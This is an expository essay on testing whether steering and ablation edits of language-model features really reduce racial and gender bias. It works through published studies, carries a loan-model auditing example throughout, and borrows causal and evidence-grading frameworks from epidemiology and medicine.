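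The model's general knowledge held up fairly well when each of the 29 features was steered between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. ±5 is therefore a practical limit for steering, not a measure of the features' natural range.

Within the usable range, the features often had effects that their labels did not suggest. One feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Someone who had measured only gender bias would have concluded that the feature controlled gender bias in particular. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

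Anthropic also found that steering towards a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the same test. As with any steering result, this does not show that the feature caused the original bias.

The measurements were noisy because Anthropic estimated each probability from only 10 sampled answers. Anthropic also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some effects may come from distorting how the model processed the question. In preliminary tests on the political questions, changing the prompt was about as selective as steering.

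Later work confirmed that steering can change the intended behaviour but also have unwanted effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more harmless ones, and its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell. Other researchers have used directions built for a chosen attribute instead of autoencoder features. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, extracted a direction for gender without labelled examples and used it to reduce gender bias. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained one direction for each of eight kinds of bias, and picked the layer where a linear boundary best separated the examples. That criterion measures how detectable the bias is, so it can't guarantee that steering will change only the bias.

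### Why a specific-looking feature can move other things

Mueller, Lee and colleagues studied off-target effects under more controlled conditions in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They generated sentences from a grammar that set four properties independently: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. Most features responded to only one property, but each property was spread over many features.

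By the standards of detection, then, the features were specific. To test whether they were also specific when changed, Mueller and colleagues steered the most influential feature for each value of each property (such as positive sentiment) and used probes on the last layer to see what else moved. They defined selectivity as

$$S = \frac{|\text{change in } \log p(\text{target})|}{\text{sum of } |\text{change in } \log p| \text{ over values of the other properties}}.$$

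In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, autoencoder and training data, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33. A score of 0.3 means that the values of the other properties together changed more than three times as much as the target. A few features scored much higher, up to 2.74.

Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that the features acted on separate parts of the activations, rather than overlapping so that steering one also moved another.

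A small example shows how features can be separate and still have side effects. Suppose that F responds only to race and that another feature, $I$, responds only to income. Later layers compute two results from them:

$$\text{lead of "approve"} = 2I - F, \qquad \text{politeness of the letter} = 3 - F.$$

F and $I$ do not overlap, and their effects on the lead add up. But changing F changes both the letter and the decision, because later layers use F for each. We could not have learned this from when F is active.

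The study probably exaggerates how bad the problem is in ordinary use, because in the main tests Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data. The last-layer probes also can't show what the model would go on to write. Still, even if a feature's label names a single concept, the auditor can't infer that changing the feature will affect only that concept.

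### What to measure

To support the claim that F is a bias feature rather than a feature for race or gender, the auditor has to measure more than the original outcome gap. Suppose she tries three edits on the lender's model, and each closes the 6-point gap in approvals between men and women.

| | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approvals | 6 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
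| Gap in average loan offered | $900 | $50 | $880 | $0 |
| Pronouns correct in file notes | 98% | 98% | 97% | 60% |
| Score on a general test | 70% | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Applications approved | 37% | 40% | 37% | 0% |

After Edit A, the model approves women at the rate it used to approve men, and little else changes. After Edit B, women still get smaller loans than men, so the edit has removed only one sign of the bias. Edit C has broken the model, which now treats men and women equally only because it rejects everyone. A real edit to a hiring model had the same effect.

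Gonen and Goldberg's finding is the reason for the second row, and the auditor should choose that row's measure before she designs the edit. The pronoun test should include hard cases, such as long notes that mention several people, because the model may still pass easy ones after an edit causes damage that would matter elsewhere. She should also run a sham control for every row.

She also needs large tests, because finding no damage in a small test is weak evidence that there is none. If the edited model gets all 100 pronouns right in a test, its true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a bank that writes 100,000 file notes a year would get the pronoun wrong in about 3,000 of them.

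## Whether a finding holds for other prompts, tasks and models

An edit can pass all of these tests on the bank's current loan applications and fail on next year's. By then the bank may have reworded its prompt, added another kind of loan or switched to a newer model. Hill's viewpoint of consistency is about whether other studies find the same result, but it doesn't cover what to conclude when they don't. Two studies with different results can both be right if the effect differs between their populations.

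### When an effect carries over

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines transportability as a licence to apply an effect measured in an experiment to a new population, where researchers can observe but not experiment. Whether they can apply it depends on effect modifiers, circumstances that make the effect larger, smaller or opposite. For example, if a drug works better in young people, a trial in a city with a young population will overstate the drug's benefit in a city with an older one.

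For a language model, the population is the set of prompts it receives, and any feature of a prompt could be a modifier. In the loan model, neutralising F under Black-associated names raised approvals from 340 to 370. Suppose that the 1,000 applications were for three kinds of loan:

| Kind of loan | Applications | Approved before | Approved with F neutralised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 500 | 150 (30%) | 200 (40%) | +10 points |
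| Car | 300 | 120 (40%) | 120 (40%) | 0 |
| Business | 200 | 70 (35%) | 50 (25%) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 370 (37%) | +3 points |

The average gain of 3 points doesn't match the result for any of the three groups. F's response to the name hurts home loan applicants, doesn't affect car loan approvals and helps business owners. If the auditor reported only the average, the bank would delete F and turn down 20 more business loans without knowing why.

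The same table lets her predict the effect at another lender. If $e(z)$ is the effect for loans of kind $z$, and $P^*(z)$ is the share of that kind in the new population, then

$$\text{average effect in the new population}=\sum_z e(z)\,P^*(z).$$

For a lender with 20% home loans, 30% car loans and 50% business loans, the average effect is $0.2\times10+0.3\times0+0.5\times(-10)=-3$ points, so neutralising F in the same model now lowers approvals.

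This calculation assumes that the effect for each kind of loan is the same at both lenders. It also can't estimate the effect for student loans, which the auditor never tested. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers seldom spell out such assumptions and instead list what might go wrong.

As long as a model's weights stay the same, the effect of a given edit can vary only with the prompt. An auditor can therefore look for what changes the effect by rewriting prompts. An epidemiologist has a harder task, because a patient's response to a drug may depend on a gene that nobody has measured.

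### Race subspaces in two small models

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested whether an edit that reduces racial bias in one task also works in others. They wrote artificial applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs, with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian names in both tasks, while LLaMA 3.2 3B favoured Asian names most.

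They measured bias by giving the same qualifications to an applicant from each of four racial groups and taking the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all applications, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two of the groups and rejects the other two.

To find where Gemma represents race, they used interchange interventions, a form of patching in which the experimenters learn what to patch. Take a target application from Scott and a source application from Deandre, who has different grades. The model first judges Scott's application with Deandre's name on it, which shows what the new name really does. It then judges Scott's original application while the experimenters copy part of the activations from Deandre's run:

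$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{target}}+P(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}}).$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a list of activations that lies in a chosen subspace. Training adjusts the subspace so that the patched answers match the answers to the real name swap as often as possible. A good subspace must carry the influence of Deandre's name without carrying his grades.

Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the two answers match. It reached 85% in admissions and 84% in hiring for Gemma, and about 72% for LLaMA. Guessing would score about 50%, because Nguyen and Tan balanced the pairs. Copying the whole layer did worse than copying the best subspace, as we'd expect if copying the whole layer also copied the grades.

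These results are good evidence that the subspace can carry the effect of a name, but it is large, spanning 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. The search also favors any subspace with the right effect, so it could in principle find a dormant pathway like the one in the two-neuron example.

To reduce Gemma's bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They did this in one layer, at the last token of the prompt.

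| Source of the subspace | Test | Bias score before | After | Acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 64% | 67% |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, running text | Admissions, bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, bulleted list | Admissions, running text | 10.94 | 6.44 | 57% | 59% |
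| Admissions, race implied by name | Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 54% | 74% |

The first two rows show reductions of 57% and 38%. The 57% is a reduction only in the size of the gap. The edit also reversed the gap's direction, from a 12-point lead for White over Black applicants to a 5-point lead for Black applicants.

The subspace from admissions also seemed to work in hiring. But setting a random subspace of the same size to zero lowered the score in hiring too, from 7.28 to 3.95. Nguyen and Tan don't report the fair comparison, which would average the random subspace instead of zeroing it.

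When the prompt was changed from running text to a bulleted list, the edited model rejected almost everyone. The paper describes this change of format as seemingly innocuous, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. One told Gemma to be very selective and stated an acceptance rate of 1%, while the other told it to consider carefully and stated a rate of 20%, so we can't tell whether the bullets or the instructions caused the failure. It is also unclear why a subspace learned from lists worked on running text when one learned from running text failed on lists.

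Stating the applicant's race instead of giving a name reversed the bias. Gemma then accepted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57 to 71% of the other groups. The edit greatly reduced this gap, but so did replacing the entire layer with its average.

A low bias score can also come from a broken model. In another version of the edit, Nguyen and Tan set the whole race subspace to zero. In admissions, this lowered the score to 2.60, and the model still worked. In hiring, it lowered the score to exactly 0, because Gemma rejected every applicant. Zeroing a random subspace had the same result, so the score of 0 was not specific to the race subspace.

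The results were worse for LLaMA, where averaging the race subspace in the hiring task raised the bias score from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants and fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants. With the subspace from the admissions task, LLaMA accepted every applicant.

### Directions from synthetic data in larger models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had much more success transferring an edit between settings. They asked models to screen 111 real resumes for IT jobs, changing the names and pronouns. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps between groups were small. When they added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

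Details of the prompt interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. Including Meta's company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed these gaps, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it made little difference.

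They then edited the activations of four open models. They took their directions from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios, partly because Nguyen and Tan's subspaces had transferred so poorly between prompts. To get one direction for race and another for gender, they subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other at each layer, and scaled the result so that highly variable neurons didn't dominate. At every layer and token, they then made the smallest change that set each feature to the midpoint between the two groups' average values.

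The table gives the results for race with Meta's description, averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. A negative lead means the model favoured White candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Black candidates' lead before | After | Interview rate before | After | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 points |
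| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 points | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 points | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 points | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 points |

Across all the settings they tested, the average gaps after the edit were below 2.5 points.

In the most impressive test, Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous resumes about an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the White universities by about 1 and 2 points respectively. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, but the edit used directions built from signals of race in unrelated scenarios, which would be unlikely to remove a preference for either.

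The interview rates suggest that the edit may have changed more than bias. Setting race to a midpoint should most naturally leave the overall rate between the two groups' original rates. Before the edit, Mistral interviewed 33.9% of White and 45.5% of Black candidates. Afterward it interviewed 32.9% overall, so it closed the gap almost entirely by interviewing fewer Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B started at 48.3% for White and 58.6% for Black candidates and ended at 67.0% overall, above both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't easily explain a rate outside the original range.

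The paper doesn't report a sham control that applies the same edit along random directions, which could help here. Mass rejection can't explain the result, since all four models still accepted a reasonable number of candidates. For Gemma-3 12B, however, some of the gap might have closed because the edit made the model more lenient and moved many candidates away from the cutoff.

### Why the two studies differ

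The studies differ in so many ways that we can't attribute the difference in results to any one of them.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion |
| What they changed | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
| How they found it | Training it to reproduce the effect of a new name on decisions | Subtracting average activations |
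| Where they changed it | One layer, last token | Every layer, every token |
| New value | Average or zero | Midpoint between two groups |
| Measure of success | Differences on each application | Difference in overall rates |

Karvonen and Marks tested the choice of new value most directly. In their preliminary experiments, setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, while setting them to the midpoint worked for all four models. Nguyen and Tan also found that averaging transferred better than zeroing. But averaging failed on the bulleted list, so the new value can't be the whole explanation.

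Nguyen and Tan provide partial evidence on the size of the edit. They found that editing smaller subspaces removed bias better because it interfered less with everything else. They do not report testing a single direction, and they chose the subspace size for its performance on the original task rather than on new ones.

Nobody seems to have tested whether it matters how many layers and tokens the experimenters change. It plausibly does, because if an auditor changes only one layer at the last token, the positions that hold the applicant's name still contain information about race, and later layers can still use it. Changing every layer and token prevents this. Model size has been only partly tested. Karvonen and Marks's edit closed most of the gap in both the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3, but they didn't try it on a model as small as Nguyen and Tan's. We also don't know whether a subspace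 trained on the decisions in one prompt overfits that prompt. The simplest experiment would be to apply Karvonen and Marks's edit to Gemma 2B on Nguyen and Tan's prompts, and then restrict it to one layer.

Some of the difference in results comes from how the papers measure bias. When Nguyen and Tan applied their admissions subspace to hiring, White applicants' lead over Black applicants fell from 9.75 points to 0.75. That edit would have counted as a success by Karvonen and Marks's measure.

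### What an average over prompts can hide

Race can still affect many decisions even when the difference in overall rates vanishes. After Nguyen and Tan's edit in hiring, Gemma accepted between 66% and 67.5% of applications from each of the four groups, but the bias score was still 5.31. The four decisions on an application have a standard deviation of 0.433 if one differs from the rest and 0.5 if they split evenly, so the score implies that 11 to 12% of applications still got different decisions for different groups. The overall rates were close because these differences mostly cancelled out across applications.

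The bias Karvonen and Marks measured varied between prompts. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 0.7 percentage points on average across four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. With one version it favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2. A company would use only one version, so the bias in its decisions could be larger than the average. The figure for each version comes from 222 pairs, so 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 decisions, and chance may explain some of the variation.

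Effects can differ even more between individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 kinds of behaviour. Steering worked on average but pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

They computed each direction by averaging the differences between pairs of examples, and they also found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. An auditor could check this in advance and treat widely varying directions as a warning sign. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that a single direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour.

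The direction found also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Braun and colleagues built directions for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07 (almost perpendicular), yet they steered the model about equally well. Two auditors could therefore report very different directions for race that have similar effects on the model's outputs.

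### Other models

A direction found in one model can't carry over to another, because the numbers in the second model's activations represent different things. An auditor can claim only that F has a counterpart in the new model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the weights.

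Similar models can have the same kind of component in different places. Trott examined attention heads that look at the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine versions of each size trained from different random weights. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably. So layer 24 may be the wrong place to look for a bias feature, even in a near copy of the lender's model.

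The same components can also succeed on new prompts through a different mechanism. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John. The tests used variants of those sentences on which the accepted explanation predicts the circuit will fail. The circuit still succeeded, through a mechanism the explanation had left out. Success on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that an explanation carries over, unless the explanation predicted that success.

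Some findings seem to hold across models. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that behaviours easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in others. But when Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma and Qwen along race-linked directions, the two models showed opposite patterns.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Karvonen and Marks's edit. The closest follow-up is by Fuentes and Mueller, who reused the hiring task but steered the models along their own expertise direction instead of neutralising race. This steering affected hiring in all three models, although they had not built the direction from resumes. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise lowered its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without steering, however, the relation between expertise scores and decisions differed across models. The candidates Llama rejected often had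 higher scores than those it accepted, the reverse of the pattern in the Gemma models.

Other work in 2026 repeated only the behavioural tests. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when judging Japanese resumes, even when told to ignore names and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications, and found that the direction of bias had reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured White-associated names, while others favoured Black-associated names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. If the lender upgrades its model, the new one may not show the loss of approvals that F explained.

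### How to test whether a finding carries over

The auditor should test F on prompts that were not used to find it. Karvonen and Marks came close to this by taking their directions from artificial scenarios and testing them on real resumes, but they chose the midpoint only after preliminary experiments.

For the loan model, she might use running-text applications for home and car loans, with 20 surnames from each group. She uses these to choose the direction, the layer and the value to set the direction to, then keeps all three fixed. Before running anything else, she writes down a numerical prediction. For example, neutralising F should recover between 8 and 12 points for home loans with new surnames, and a sham edit of the same size should recover less than 1 point.

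She then changes one thing at a time. One test set has new surnames, another presents the same facts as a list, and a third contains business loans. If she changed everything together and the edit failed, she wouldn't know why, just as we don't know why with Nguyen and Tan's bulleted list. Karvonen and Marks's results show that details of a prompt can interact, so she can test combinations later.

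On each set, she first measures the outcome gap without the edit to check that there is one to close. She also reports approval rates for each group and each kind of loan, because an average could mask a mass rejection or a reversal.

A failure on business loans would suggest that the effect depends on the kind of loan, and she could use this in her next prediction. But she should test that prediction on new applications, because a pattern she noticed after a failure may be a coincidence.

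To judge how widely the edit works, she has to count wordings of the prompt as well as applications. If she runs ten thousand applications with the same wording, she has tested only one wording. Even if the edit closes the gap in all ten of ten randomly chosen wordings, it could still fail in about a quarter of the wordings the bank might use, because an edit that fails in 26% of wordings would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

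## How much evidence to require before acting

The bank must decide what to do with its model long before the auditor has tried every wording. Hill ended his 1965 lecture by discussing this kind of decision. He thought scientists should judge whether an association is causal without considering the consequences of their answer. But people in occupational medicine usually want to act, and he accepted that they would demand more evidence for some actions than for others.

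He thought relatively slight evidence might be enough for doctors to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because no great harm would follow if the drug turned out to be safe. Fair evidence might be enough for a factory to replace an oil that probably causes cancer with one that does not. But he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

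Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, suggest that this passage may matter more than the nine viewpoints that made the lecture famous. They also think Hill chose his first example badly. He dismissed the preferences of women with morning sickness, who would bear any harm from restricting the drug, and gave no support for his view that the harm would be small.

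They add that changing nothing is also a decision. If the bank waits for better evidence about F, applications under Black-associated names will keep losing 60 approvals per 1,000.

### A threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the diagnosis behind an action is right. If it is right, acting brings a benefit $B$ compared with doing nothing. If it is wrong, acting does harm $C$. On average, acting is worth

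$$pB-(1-p)C,$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Medical researchers developed this rule in the 1970s for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, but doctors have not used it widely. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the benefit and $H$ is the harm, so it depends only on the ratio of the two. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a low threshold, because the disease can kill quickly, and chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung as a case where doctors want to be nearly certain.

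Suppose the bank could neutralise F while the model runs. If F produces the gap, this is worth 10 units to the bank and its applicants. If not, the edit does 2 units of harm before someone notices and switches it off. The bank should make the edit if the probability that F produces the gap is above $2/(10+2)\approx 0.17$, even if the diagnosis is probably wrong.

Withdrawing the model might also bring a benefit of 10 if the model is biased. But if it isn't, the harm might be 30, because every applicant would wait weeks for a loan officer, who could be more biased than the model. The threshold is now $30/(10+30)=0.75$. At even odds, the edit does 4 units of net good on average, while withdrawal does 10 units of net harm.

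An action that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another action may be better still. Suppose the value of both actions depends on whether the gap is real, and the edit would remove half of the gap, for a benefit of 5 units. If the bank is 80% sure the gap is real, withdrawal passes its threshold with an expected value of 2 units, but the edit has an expected value of 3.6. Withdrawal becomes the better choice only when the bank is more than about 85% sure.

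The bank can also test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this, one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating at once. Suppose a patching test on new names costs 0.2 units. F would pass it 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the bank makes the edit only after a pass, testing is worth

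$$0.8p\times10-0.1(1-p)\times2-0.2=8.2p-0.4,$$

while editing at once is worth $12p-2$. The bank should therefore do nothing if $p$ is below about 0.05, test if it is between 0.05 and 0.42, and edit straight away if it is higher.

A test's value depends mostly on how often F would pass it if the diagnosis were wrong. If the auditor starts at $p=0.3$, a pass on this patching test raises $p$ to 0.77. Suppose she instead steers F to ten times its natural maximum, and decisions flip 95% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. A pass then raises $p$ only to 0.31. Sham controls and new names help because they make F less likely to pass when the diagnosis is wrong.

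These numbers are all hard to estimate, and the people who estimate $B$ and $C$ may have an interest in the answer. A rough estimate can still be enough to decide if $p$ is far from the threshold. *A precautionary public health protection strategy* makes this kind of rough judgement about magnetic fields from power lines and childhood leukaemia, without calculating a threshold. It accepts only inexpensive measures because the health benefit of reducing exposure appears small and uncertain.

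### What each action depends on

The actions open to the bank depend on different claims about F, and some don't depend on F at all.

| Action | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Further audit | No claim about F; a reasonable suspicion is enough | The original audit, or a difference in F between the two sets of names |
| Monitoring | F is present, and still tracks race in new applications | Accuracy on new surnames, repeated when the applicants or the model change |
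| Edit at run time | Changing F can change decisions, and specifically closes the gap in the applications the bank expects | A fresh paired-name audit with F neutralised, a sham control and checks for damage |
| Retraining aimed at F | F produces the gap, including in new applications | Patching F in both directions first, then a complete new audit of the retrained model |
| Withdrawal | The gap is real and will continue; no claim about F | A paired-name audit on the bank's own kinds of application |
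| Public statement of cause | F is present, the model uses it and it produces the gap, in every setting the statement covers | Patching in both directions, several kinds of ablation, sham controls, new names and new wordings |

To withdraw the model, the bank needs strong evidence that the decisions are biased but no evidence about the cause, because withdrawal stops the decisions whatever produces the gap. The bank would need evidence about F only if it wanted to withdraw a model whose decisions looked fair.

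Retraining is similar if the bank trains the model on decisions that are the same under both names. If it trains the model to suppress F, F has to be the right target. The model might also learn to carry the same information in another direction. Because retraining changes the weights, the auditor can't assume her findings about the old F still apply.

A public statement is easy to make, but it needs the most evidence. If the bank announces that F causes racial bias and is wrong, other lenders may delete a harmless feature and stop looking for the real problem. The bank can lower that risk by reporting only the experimental result, such as "Neutralising F recovered 30 of the 60 lost approvals in our test." To call F a *bias* feature, the auditor would also need the selectivity tests that distinguish bias from an ordinary representation of race.

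### Grading evidence in medicine

Medicine has formal systems for judging $p$ separately from $B$ and $C$, though they use words instead of probabilities. The best known is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains that GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately classifies recommendations as strong or weak. A strong recommendation means most patients should get the treatment, while a weak one means the right choice may depend on what a patient values.

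*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering a certainty rating, and all of them could apply to F:

- *Risk of bias:* the auditor chose F using the same applications on which she tested it.
- *Imprecision:* she used only a few surnames.
- *Inconsistency:* the effect reversed for business loans.
- *Indirectness:* she steered F to values that no real application produces.
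- *Publication bias:* she tried 50 features and reported one.

Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is large, if there is a dose-response gradient, or if the remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 agents are carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A agents probably are, and Group 2B agents possibly are. IARC (2019) distinguishes a hazard, which can cause cancer, from a risk, which is the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure, and it assesses only hazards. An agent in Group 1 therefore isn't necessarily more dangerous than one in Group 2B.

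The distinction between hazard and risk closely matches the one between a feature that can change decisions and a feature that produces the gap. Steering can show that F is a hazard, but to assess the risk, an auditor has to measure the values F takes in real applications and how those values affect decisions.

For Group 1, IARC usually requires human studies that rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. But an agent can also qualify if there is strong evidence of a cancer-causing mechanism in exposed people and sufficient evidence from animals. So IARC lets evidence of a mechanism make up for missing evidence about outcomes in people, depending on the mechanism and where it was observed. Without any evidence from exposed people or from human cells or tissues, an agent is normally classified no higher than Group 2B.

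IARC makes no policy recommendations, because governments differ in their priorities. GRADE users go on to make recommendations, but that step has its own article, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). An auditor could likewise report how certain she is about F without telling the bank what to do.

### Standards proposed for interpretability

The Mechanistic Validity website, cited earlier on gender bias circuits, draws on both Hill and GRADE. Its page *Verdicts* sorts claims about a model's mechanisms into five tiers. The last column applies each tier to the loan model.

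| Tier | Main evidence required | Example for F |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined mechanism, a testable prediction and a measurement | F differs between the names |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than a random control of equal size | Neutralising F shrinks the gap more than a sham does |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient and specific, and the result repeats | Raising F alone creates a gap but leaves other behaviour alone |
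| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, including on new prompts or another model size | Patching and an analysis of the weights both identify F |
| Validated within scope | A complete account, with a new numerical prediction confirmed | The auditor can trace the name's whole route to the decision |

The weakest type of evidence sets the tier, so strong results of one kind can't make up for a serious gap in another. This is better than awarding a point for each of Hill's viewpoints. Two other verdicts are outside the ranking: "underdetermined", when several explanations fit equally well, and "disconfirmed".

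The ladder's second step can miss a feature that contributes to the bias. If F and G are each enough for a denial, neutralising F alone changes nothing, so F would stay in the lowest tier. A feature's tier also depends on how the auditor describes the behaviour. If the auditor describes it as approving loans, a feature for credit history might rise several tiers without explaining any of the difference in decisions between the names.

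*Verdicts* places most published circuit findings in the second tier. Its main example of the fifth is a tiny network that does modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. A bank that waited for the fifth tier would probably never act, and it shouldn't wait if the edit is easy and reversible.

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule instead of a grade. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports any such claim. It should then list the assumptions, test at least one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The loan auditor might write that she is making a causal claim about these 1,000 applications, based on patching F between paired runs. She would list the assumption that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and test it by patching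 only the part of F that later layers can read.

Lin and Liu's main complaint is that researchers report a successful measurement, such as a large patching effect, as if it established the assumptions behind it. They audited ten papers and found that five did this and three partly did. The other two, which kept the measurement separate from the assumptions, were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu judged that none of the ten papers included a test that could falsify the paper's assumptions.

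That audit used one coder and papers that Lin and Liu picked, so it can't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers made the substitution, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They agreed on how far papers disclosed their assumptions only 57% of the time, not much better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.26).

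Lin and Liu consider their firmest result to be that none of the 30 papers had a section on its assumptions. But an abstract alone wouldn't show whether a paper had such a section, so the audit of ten papers, which included their main text, is better evidence on this point despite being smaller. The proposal to include these sections doesn't depend on either count, since a reader can't evaluate a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate.

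*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) makes a third proposal, Predict-Intervene-Validate, which requires new tests. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on models she hasn't seen. She then intervenes at several strengths, with controls. Last, she checks whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

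Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in small recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interventions on the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. More usefully, 13 of the 15 hypotheses failed thresholds set in advance, which gives more reason to trust the ones that passed.

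The procedure may be hard to apply to large language models, because training 300 versions of one is expensive and a lender cares about only one model. The loan auditor could instead make blind predictions about new names and prompts, but her result would then apply to one model rather than to a population of models.

An auditor could combine these proposals by disclosing her assumptions, registering a prediction and then grading the result. But the bank would still learn only how likely the diagnosis is. It would have to work out the benefit and harm of each action itself.

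### If an edit works, is a diagnosis necessary?

Suppose the bank neutralises F, and the gap falls from 6 points to 3 in a new audit with different names. An engineer might argue that nobody needs to know whether F really caused the gap, because the edit has already helped.

Hill's lecture supports this view well. He thought the decisive question was whether changing something in the environment would change how often people fell ill. He described about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when about one such death was expected, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one would have been surprising. The refinery had changed some of its processes in 1923, before anyone recognised the danger. Men who started work after that year had no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer. The danger had gone,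 although nobody had identified the substance responsible.

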